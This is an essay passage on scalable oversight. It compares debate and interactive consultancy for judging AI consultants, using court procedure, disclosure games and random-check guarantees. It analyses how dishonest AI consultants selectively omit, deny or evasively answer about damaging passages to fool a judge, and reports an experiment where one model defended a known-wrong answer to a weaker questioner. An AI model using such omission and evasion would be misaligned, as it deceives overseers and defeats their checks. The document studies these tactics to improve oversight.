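Later research gives more support to the explanation of why the technique works than to the 85% figure. *Police officers’ use of evidence to elicit admissions*, a later study based on a fictitious case, cites several experiments for the same pattern, in which guilty suspects who don't know what evidence the investigator has typically contradict it and innocent suspects do so much less.

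### Why the judge of a consultant can't do the same

The technique works only if the interviewer knows a relevant fact, the suspect does not know that the interviewer knows it, and honest and dishonest suspects respond differently to questions about it.

If a suspect denies touching a briefcase, an interviewer who has the suspect's fingerprints from it knows that the denial is false. An interviewer without that evidence can't tell the denial from a truthful one. The judge in a hidden-passage consultancy has no such evidence either, so when a consultant says that nothing in the story supports the other answer, the judge can't tell whether that is true.

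The consultant also knows what the judge knows, because nearly everything the judge has learned about the story came from the consultant. It is as if the police had read a suspect the whole case file before the interview. Unlike a suspect, who has to answer on the spot, the consultant can reread the story before replying.

The third condition is also doubtful. Hartwig asked her mock suspects about their strategies, and the innocent ones most often said they had just told it as it happened. Of these, 83% expected the interviewer to believe them, many because they thought their innocence showed. But honest consultants in the 2024 study also had reason to quote selectively, so even a judge who secretly knew about an awkward passage couldn't conclude much from a consultant's failure to mention it. A denial that the passage exists would be much stronger evidence.

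The AI judge who already knew about AlphaGo came close to using the technique. The judge of *Muck Man* did something different by asking for the missing words. The consultant could also see the position numbers, so the request was less a trap than a demand that the consultant couldn't refuse without looking dishonest.

Experimenters could give the judge some real evidence by letting them read a few random pages of the story without telling the consultant which ones. A judge who had read a tenth of the story would have roughly a one in ten chance of having seen any particular short passage. The judge would probably miss a given omission, but a consultant who knew about the arrangement would have a reason to avoid flat denials. Neither the 2023 study nor the 2024 study tried this.

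### What advocates find and what they pass on

Courts have long relied on people who want to win. In an adversarial system, such as the American or English one, each side looks for evidence and presents its own case. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral judge or magistrate leads the investigation and does much of the questioning. Real systems mix the two, but a purely adversarial system roughly corresponds to debate, and a purely inquisitorial one to a consultancy with an active judge.

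*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested how an attorney's role affects the evidence that reaches the court. In the study, 104 first-year law students prepared a case about a man who stabbed a friend during a tavern fight and claimed self-defence. The students bought facts with points, and each additional fact cost more, as it would in a real investigation. They then chose which facts to pass on.

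Half the students were partisans, who represented one of the two men and could earn more if he won. The others were neutral, with instructions to help the court reach a fair decision and no financial stake in the result. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured one side.

Partisans searched harder than neutral attorneys only when most of the facts were against them. In that situation, they bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for neutral attorneys and about 18 for partisans with a strong case. Defenders of the adversarial system often make the broader claim that partisans generally search harder, which these results do not support.

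Neutral attorneys passed on nearly the same mixture of facts that they had found, whereas partisans left out almost everything that hurt their side. Lind and colleagues paired the attorneys to see what a court would hear from two of them:

| Share of the discovered facts that favour one party | Share presented by two neutral attorneys | Share presented by that party's partisan and a neutral attorney | Share presented by two opposing partisans |
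|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 25% | About 33% | About 36% |
| 50% | About 50% | 60% | About 50% |
| 75% | About 75% | 88% | About 64% |

The researchers didn't include a court that hears only one partisan, the closest equivalent to a consultancy, but their measure of bias allows an estimate. When only 25% of the facts supported a partisan facing a neutral colleague, he moved the share of favourable facts in his presentation about 95% of the way from the true figure to 100%. When 75% of the facts supported him, he moved it 94% of the way. The share of favourable facts he presented would then be about 96% in the first case and 99% in the second. A court that heard him alone could hardly tell from the proportions whether his case was weak or strong.

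The number of favourable facts an advocate can produce might still be informative. Partisans with a weak case bought more facts, but only about six of those facts would have been favourable, compared with about 15 for partisans with a strong case. A judge who kept asking for more support might therefore exhaust a dishonest advocate's supply sooner. This gives some support to the 2023 study's advice to press consultants for plenty of evidence, although the wrong answers in that study were chosen to be tempting, and sessions rarely lasted long enough for a consultant to run out of quotes.

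The table's third column of figures suggests that adding a neutral source helps less than one might hope. The neutral attorney passed on facts for both sides and the partisan only facts for one, so the total still leaned towards the partisan's side. An opposing partisan corrected this lean when the evidence was balanced, but overcorrected when it wasn't, because the side with the weaker case searched harder. Lind and colleagues see the overcorrection as possible protection against an unlucky selection of facts, although it makes the weaker case look stronger than it is if the original selection was accurate.

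That matters for debate too, because a judge who hears equally long arguments for a true and a false answer may think the question is closer than it is. But the experiment measured only what attorneys presented. Nobody questioned them and no court reached a verdict, so it doesn't show which procedure would have produced more correct decisions.

### When the other side has a clue

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker, Vyborna and colleagues (2000) compared how well questioning under each procedure brought out a hidden fact that would damage one of the parties. In some cases only that party knew the fact, and in others the opposing party had a clue to it.

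The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew the fact, and the adversarial procedure did better when the other side had a clue about it. An opponent who knows nothing useful is therefore not necessarily better at extracting the truth than a neutral questioner. This lends some support to questioning a lone expert and suggests that debate's advantage depends on what the opponent knows.

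In a hidden-passage debate, the opponent has much more than a clue, and can quote the damaging passage without getting the other side to admit anything. But if an AI system knows something about its own work that no second system can inspect, an opponent would have to question it much as a human judge does, and might lose most of the advantage seen in the reading experiments.

Sometimes neither procedure reveals the fact, but someone still has to decide. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) studied whether the two systems treat such cases differently. Someone judging a consultant faces the same problem whenever they ask for contrary evidence and get none.

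Theory doesn't settle which system is better either. Shin favours the adversarial one in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) find that neither dominates in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*.

### Objections to the adversarial system

Michael and colleagues discuss several complaints about adversarial litigation that could also apply to debate between AI systems. A skilled advocate can win with tricks. In American criminal cases, the prosecution often has more money and better access to laboratories and the crime scene. Lawyers can keep evidence secret to surprise an unprepared opponent. Trials can become so long and expensive that defendants accept a plea bargain against their own interests. Advocates may distort the facts, for example in how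 they handle witnesses.

Some of these problems are easier to deal with when the advocates are machines. Developers can use the same model on both sides, which removes most differences in skill and resources, and a long debate costs far less than a long trial. Equality between the parties seems to matter. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) presents a model in which the adversarial system produces better settlements when the parties are evenly matched, but the inquisitorial system does better once the imbalance is more than moderate.

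However, using the same model for both jobs doesn't make them equally hard. It may be easy to make a false answer attractive and tedious to refute it. Michael and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether weighing two opposing accounts of the facts reliably leads to the truth.

They object that the inquisitorial alternative assumes what the research is trying to achieve, since an AI system could serve as a neutral magistrate only if its developers had already found a way to make it seek the truth. The neutral attorneys of 1973 reported the evidence faithfully because they had no stake in the verdict and did as they were told, and a supervisor can't assume either of an untrusted model.

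This is a good objection to letting an AI system run the inquiry, but it has less force against interactive consultancy, because the neutral questioner there is the human judge, and nobody doubts that the judge wants the correct answer. Unlike a magistrate, however, the judge can't send investigators to find out what happened and has to rely on the consultant.

### Powers that courts have

The law helps questioners even in an adversarial trial, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury. The consultants in these experiments faced no penalty for lying beyond the risk of losing. Developers could penalise a model during training whenever someone exposed a lie, but this would not address lies that nobody noticed.

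Perjury law is also much better at deterring false statements than omissions. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully answered that his company once had an account in Zurich, but didn't mention that he had had a personal one. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true, and said it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again. Dishonest consultants often evade questions in the same way, and it is the judge's job to notice and ask again.

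That lawyer could at least have noticed that the reply was about the company. Cross-examination is harder when the answer leaves no visible gap, and it can also do harm. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a questioner who tries to persuade the court that the other side has withheld something, and conclude that this makes decisions worse without appropriate safeguards.

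Unlike the consultants, lawyers also have some duties to disclose information that hurts their case, although the rules leave them considerable discretion. American prosecutors, for example, must hand over important evidence that favours the defence.

The biggest difference between courts and consultancy is that courts can compel people to produce documents. A lawyer who has obtained a company's emails can ask a witness about a meeting while already holding the record of it. The trained police interviewers were in the same position. A consultancy judge can ask for a particular passage of the story, but only the consultant can supply it. If judges could open the passage themselves, the consultant could no longer trim it, though the judges would still have to work out which passage to open.

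## Why questions seldom reveal what a consultant leaves out

A judge can learn from a consultant's answer only if honest and dishonest consultants would tend to answer differently. A small probability model shows how little the judge learns when a consultant denies that contrary evidence exists.

### What a denial is worth

Suppose the judge starts at even odds and asks whether there is evidence against the consultant's answer. Honest consultants always say there is none, and dishonest consultants say so with probability d. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a consultant who denies it is dishonest is

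(½ × d) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × d) = d ÷ (1 + d)

If dishonest consultants always deny the evidence, the chance that the consultant is dishonest stays at 0.5 after a denial, so the judge has used a turn and learned nothing. If they deny it 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.44, which gives the judge little reason to trust the consultant.

The judge would learn much more from an admission than from a denial, since only dishonest consultants ever admit anything in this model. A judge who rejects the answer after an admission and accepts it after a denial gets every honest case right. If dishonest consultants deny 80% of the time (d = 0.8), the judge also gets 20% of the dishonest cases right, for an average of 60%. But the consultant controls d, and one who wants to win has no reason to admit anything. The denial rate stays below 1 only when consultants slip up, as GPT-4 often did in 2023,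 or don't want to lie outright.

Repeating the question doesn't help much, because a consultant who has just denied that a passage exists will nearly always deny it again. Repetition would help more if a dishonest consultant decided afresh each time. With an 80% chance of denying the evidence each time, they would deny it five times in a row only 33% of the time, so five denials would lower the chance of dishonesty from 50% to 25%. Rewording the question helps only when the consultant would have to tell a new lie to keep the passage hidden.

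Honest consultants may sometimes admit contrary evidence, since most stories contain something in favour of the tempting wrong answer. Suppose honest consultants deny contrary evidence 80% of the time and dishonest ones always do. A denial then raises the chance of dishonesty from 0.5 to 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56, and an admission is a sign of honesty. The judge therefore has to know how consultants usually behave to tell what a denial means. The judge of *The Soul Eaters* misread an honest consultant's admission.

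### Searching a story one request at a time

A request for a particular part of the story is harder to evade, but the judge has to guess where to look. An average story of 27,700 characters divides into about 55 blocks at the 2023 study's limit of 500 quoted characters per turn. If one block settles the question and the judge picks at random, one request has a 1.8% chance of finding it. Four different requests, about as many as an average consultancy allows, would find it about 7% of the time. The judge would need 28 requests for an even chance. The study's scoring rule would deduct 1.4 points for those requests, whereas a judge who says 50% and leaves immediately loses only 1.

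An opponent who has read the story can go straight to the decisive passage, though opponents sometimes overlook it. Michael and colleagues found that judges got only about two dozen of 154 debates wrong, and that in 46% of those the honest debater hadn't made good use of important evidence. An opponent would have to miss the decisive passage more than nine times in ten to do as badly as four blind requests.

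The calculation assumes that there is only one decisive passage, that it fits inside one block, that the consultant hands over what the judge asked for, and that the judge understands it. Some of these assumptions overstate the judge's chances. A passage of 100 characters would straddle two blocks about a fifth of the time, so even a request for the right block might return only half of it. And a judge who doesn't know the plot may not see why the passage matters. But assuming a single decisive passage may understate the judge's chances, because a story may contain several. If three blocks would each settle the question, four requests would return at least one of them 21% of the time.

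Judges also have clues, such as a question about the ending or a quote that stops at a suspicious point. If a clue narrows the search to ten blocks, the chance of success with four requests rises to 40%. The gap in the consultant's quote gave the judge of *Muck Man* an even better clue. But many of the clues come from quotes, which the consultant chooses. If a dishonest consultant quotes only from parts of the story far from the damaging passage, a judge who follows up on those quotes may do worse than one who picks at random.

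In a text ten times as long, four blind requests would find a single decisive passage only 0.7% of the time. An opponent who had read the whole text could still quote that passage in one turn. If the model is roughly right, debate's advantage should grow with the amount of material, as long as the opponent can learn all of it.

### Assuming the worst from silence

The judge wouldn't need to find the passage if they could make the consultant disclose it. Economists have shown that a sceptical listener can sometimes force disclosure without an opponent. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom developed the argument around 1980, and it is probably the best theoretical case for relying on a lone expert. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) describes the result and several ways it can fail.

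Suppose each used-car seller has an inspection report that scores the car from 0 to 100, and can withhold the report but not forge it. If no one showed a report, buyers would pay for an average car, with a score of 50, so a seller with a 90 would do better by showing the report. Once the owners of good cars do this, the remaining cars have a lower average, so a seller with a 40 now gains by showing the report too. This continues until only the worst cars remain, and buyers can correctly assume that a seller who shows no report has the lowest score.

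A judge could announce that anything a consultant doesn't show will count against them, but this works only if an honest consultant can prove their case. A car seller can, because everyone knows that each car has a report, and a seller with a good one can produce it. An honest consultant may need to prove that the story contains no passage that defeats the answer. Verified quotes can prove that a passage exists, but the consultant would have to quote the entire story to prove that one doesn't.

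Ronald Dye (1985) and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) studied what happens when the listener doesn't know whether the speaker has any evidence. Suppose that only half the sellers have reports, that a seller without one can't prove it, and that scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100 whether or not there is a report. Let p be the share of sellers with reports and x the price of a car without one, as a fraction of the top price. Sellers with scores below x hide their reports, so x must equal the average quality of all the cars whose sellers show nothing:

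x = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × x × (x ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × x]

When p is one half, x is about 0.41. Sellers with scores below 41 withhold their reports, so buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who never had one, and both groups get a price of 41. The sellers without reports lose money because their cars are worth 50 on average.

Greater suspicion hurts sellers who have no report even more. If 90% of sellers have reports, the price of a car shown without one falls to 24. Fewer bad cars stay hidden, but sellers who have no report now get less than half of what their cars are worth on average. Buyers are right to pay 24, because that is the average quality of the cars whose sellers show no report.

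Rappoport proves a more general version in which speakers can have many kinds of evidence and show any permitted part of it. If the listener expects the speaker to have more evidence, the speaker gets a worse response whatever evidence they have. He compares this to a "CSI effect", in which jurors who know more about forensic science expect more evidence from the prosecution, so they are less likely to convict on the same evidence.

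Like the seller with no report, an honest consultant may be distrusted despite having nothing to hide. A judge who thinks that a long story must contain something damaging will trust every consultant less, including honest ones. At the extreme, a judge who demands proof that no contrary passage exists rejects everyone and has 50% accuracy. A dishonest consultant benefits when the judge expects little evidence, and can lower that expectation by claiming that the story barely mentions the subject.

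Scepticism still works when the consultant's answer requires a particular scene, as in the Conners session, because an honest consultant could quote that scene.

### How sceptical people really are

People often fail to treat silence as a bad sign, even when disclosure should work perfectly in theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver who had to act on it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the omissions, at least without repeated feedback.

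Senders who expected receivers to be trusting withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. A dishonest consultant who can see the judge's probabilities after every turn, as in the 2023 study, can more easily work out how much they can safely leave out.

Practice with feedback can teach receivers in this game to infer bad news from silence, because senders who stay silent usually have bad news. A consultancy judge has no such rule to learn, since honest consultants also say that the story contains nothing more. Feedback might make these judges warier without making them better at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones.

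### Why an opponent needs less from the judge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts conclude that a decision maker who relies on people with a stake in the decision may not need them to compete, provided the decision maker is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what each person wants. If the decision maker lacks this knowledge, competition isn't generally enough, but it can help when those people's interests are sufficiently opposed.

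The judge of a consultancy knows what the consultant wants but not which facts matter. A buyer can ask for the inspection report because buyers know such reports exist, but the judge in the consultancy on *The Cool War* didn't know there was a stolen car to ask about.

According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, one of Milgrom and Roberts's results is that all the information comes out if speakers can verify their claims and at least one speaker always wants the truth known. In a debate, that speaker is the debater with the correct answer. When a consultant is dishonest, nobody in the session both knows the truth and wants to reveal it.

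### Checking one thing at random

Judges who can't make a consultant volunteer damaging evidence may be able to check some of the consultant's claims themselves. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out the best way to do this when the listener has time for only one check. In one of its examples, a consultant wants a client to go ahead with a project whether or not it is a good idea.

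As another example, suppose an employer wants to hire only people who did well in both of their previous jobs, but has time to call just one of each applicant's two former employers. All applicants say they did well in both jobs. The employer can decide in advance which reference to call, let the applicant choose, or toss a coin after the applicant has described both jobs.

No rule can avoid mistakes entirely. Glazer and Rubinstein compare an applicant who did well in both jobs with one who did well only in the first and one who did well only in the second. They prove that the probabilities of a wrong decision about these three must add up to at least 1, which they call the L-principle because the three cases form an L when drawn on a grid. Rejecting the applicant who did well in both jobs is a mistake. But if the employer accepts that applicant after checking the first job, the one who did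 well only in that job could have told the same story and passed the same check. The same is true of the second job.

Tossing a coin gives error probabilities of 0, ½ and ½ for the three applicants. Always calling the first employer gives 0, 1 and 0. Rejecting everyone gives 1, 0 and 0. The errors add up to 1 under each rule, which is the minimum, so the best choice depends on how common each type of applicant is.

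With two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share s of applicants deserve the job, rejecting everyone has an error rate of s, while the coin toss has an error rate of at most (1 − s) ÷ 2. The smaller of these can't exceed one third. If half of the applicants deserve the job, as half of the consultants are honest, the coin toss is wrong at most 25% of the time.

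If there are only two facts to check, one random check could make a judge at least 75% accurate, about the same as in the human consultancies of 2023. But if a claim fails in just one of 55 places, a random check misses the problem 54 times out of 55, and the judge's accuracy is only about 51%.

A listener sometimes decides better by letting the speaker choose the evidence. Consider a case with two aspects, each with a strength between 0 and 1, where all combinations are equally likely and the listener should accept if the strengths add up to at least 1. If the listener accepts whenever the speaker shows one aspect with a strength of at least ½, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time, the same as when checking one aspect at random. Raising the requirement to ⅔ reduces the error to a sixth, because it compensates for the speaker showing the stronger aspect.

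It makes sense for a judge to hold a consultant's quotes to a higher standard than evidence found by chance, since the consultant picked them from the whole story. To set that standard, however, the judge would need to know how strong a quote a dishonest consultant can usually find, and in these experiments the stories contain good quotes for the tempting wrong answers.

Random checks do better than fixed rules when a single fact reveals nothing by itself. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other, while the judge has time to investigate only one. If each witness's testimony is equally likely to be any of three versions, a judge who checks one witness at random after the lawyer has described both testimonies is wrong a sixth of the time, compared with two ninths under the best rule that doesn't use chance. Selective omission often has this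 form, because a quote seems convincing until one reads it next to another passage.

A judge could borrow this idea by making the consultant summarise every part of the story, then choosing one to inspect. A dishonest consultant would then have to misdescribe the damaging passage instead of leaving it out. The 2023 judges could ask for summaries, but they couldn't open the story to check them.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener already has a list of the relevant facts and can check any of them without relying on the speaker. The employer knows there were two previous jobs and can call either workplace. A judge who sees only the quotes the consultant supplies has no such list and can't check the facts independently.

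### When questioning comes with a guarantee

The mathematical guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for questioning an AI model depends on similar conditions. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, and the claim and the records must stay fixed. A revised answer starts a new review. In their schedule example, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements before the conversation begins, so the model can't influence the list. The reviewer must also carry out each check correctly with a known minimum probability, even if the model presents its material confusingly.

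Suppose a check exposes a false claim with probability e if the reviewer does it properly, and the reviewer does it properly with probability c. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q = 1 − c × e

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by q after each passed check, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at 5% or less, the reviewer accepts a claim only once the score reaches 20.

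A reviewer needs many checks when a claim is false in only one place. If one of 100 requirements fails and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, each passed check raises the score by less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the reviewer would need more than 300 passed checks. For a story with 55 blocks, reading the whole story would be much easier than using the same method, which would require 164 random draws even if the reviewer never made mistakes, because the reviewer may draw the same block more than once.

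Random checks work far better when a false claim fails in many places. If 20 of the 100 requirements fail, the same reviewer needs only 16 passed checks. Some mathematical tests make even a single error easy to detect. To check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, one can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. No equivalent test is known for a passage missing from a story, where the damaging sentence may leave no trace on any other page.

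More checks also make it harder to accept a true claim. If each mistake by the reviewer could lead to a rejection, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has only about a 19% chance of completing 16 checks without a mistake. Someone who is right 99% of the time would need 14 checks and would have an 87% chance. The guarantee therefore depends on checks that are easy for a person to carry out. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested their method with people, and their figures for human reliability are assumptions.

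Judges can still ask follow-up questions when using this method. Before each round, they can set the probability of a random check, and in rounds without one they can ask about whatever seems suspicious. The guarantee has to depend on the random checks, because only they have a known chance of exposing a false claim. If half the rounds are random, the judge needs about twice as many rounds as if all of them were.

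Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another without prescribed checks, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. In a test with 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer that it had been told was wrong, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it 6% of the time. The rate was 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing. These low rates are less encouraging than they look because Haiku often didn't accept correct answers either. When Sonnet gave its own answers to the same questions, Haiku accepted only 67% of the correct ones without a change.

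On 513 harder questions from an exam covering many subjects, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a change and 25% of the right ones. Haiku could see each question in full, so hidden text can't explain this result. Haiku probably lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood.

### Letting the judge open the text

A simpler remedy is to have the system display any passage the judge chooses, so that the consultant can't trim it. The judge would only have to check that the passage came from the right place and was complete. In *Muck Man*, the judge would have seen the seven missing words at the first request.

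The judge would still have to choose the passage, so the chance of finding a single decisive block with four blind requests stays at about 7%. Automatic display probably wouldn't deter many dishonest consultants either. A consultant who would almost certainly lose by admitting the truth has little reason to avoid a 7% risk of exposure if lying offers a good chance of winning.

A search tool would give the judge a better way to choose which blocks to read. In *The Cool War*, a search for "Cubans" would probably have turned up the passage where they are arrested and, a few lines later, the complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. If six of the 55 blocks mention the Cubans and one of those blocks is decisive, a judge who reads four of the six at random has a two-thirds chance of finding it.

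Searching can also help honest consultants prove that something isn't in the story. If a consultant says that no farmer is a woman, the judge can look up every mention of a farmer and check. So a judge with a search tool can reasonably be more sceptical of a consultant who won't make a claim specific enough to search for. This partly restores the condition that the disclosure argument needs.

The judge must know that the search covers the whole text and that the consultant can't alter the results. Even then, a search only matches words, so it may miss the damaging passage if that passage uses a pronoun or describes a farmer without using the word. A search tool also changes what the experiment measures, since a judge who reads enough of the story no longer depends on the expert. That independence would be welcome in practice, but a search tool is of no use when the evidence exists only in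 what an AI model has learned and there is no text to search.

### Penalties for omissions found later

Developers could let the consultant win at first and check some sessions later. The judge wouldn't have to find the omission during the conversation, because a careful reader could take as long as necessary to look for it afterwards. If the consultant had left out something important, the developers would penalise the consultant in training.

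Whether this deters omissions depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose that leaving out a passage raises a consultant's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, that reviewers read 5% of the sessions, and that they always recognise the omission. The penalty must then be worth more than

0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 wins

If the reviewers recognise only half of the omissions, the penalty must exceed 16. A large penalty is easier to impose on an AI model than on a person, but it also makes the reviewers' mistakes more harmful.

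Almost every consultant leaves something out, so reviewers must be able to read all the evidence and decide whether the missing passage could have changed the judge's mind. If reviewers punish harmless omissions, consultants will protect themselves by quoting everything that might count against them, and the decisive sentence could get lost among trivial ones. If reviewers punish omissions only when the consultant's answer is wrong, they need to know the correct answer, and then they could reward the consultant for being right instead.

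The penalty should also apply to honest consultants who hide awkward passages. If it made them disclose contrary evidence reliably, a consultant's claim that none exists would be more informative to the judge, who would know that honest consultants make it only when it is true. Training on honest admissions made GPT-4.1 more open in Li and colleagues' experiment, but they didn't reward the model for winning. A consultant under this scheme is rewarded for winning, so it would still gain from any omission the reviewers are unlikely to notice.

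Reading a sample of sessions carefully takes a lot of work, and on difficult material people may miss the same things the judge missed. Developers could give the job to a second AI model that has access to all the evidence and earns a reward for each important omission it finds. That would probably work better than a tired human reader, but such a model is effectively an opposing debater, so developers might as well let it speak before the judge decides.
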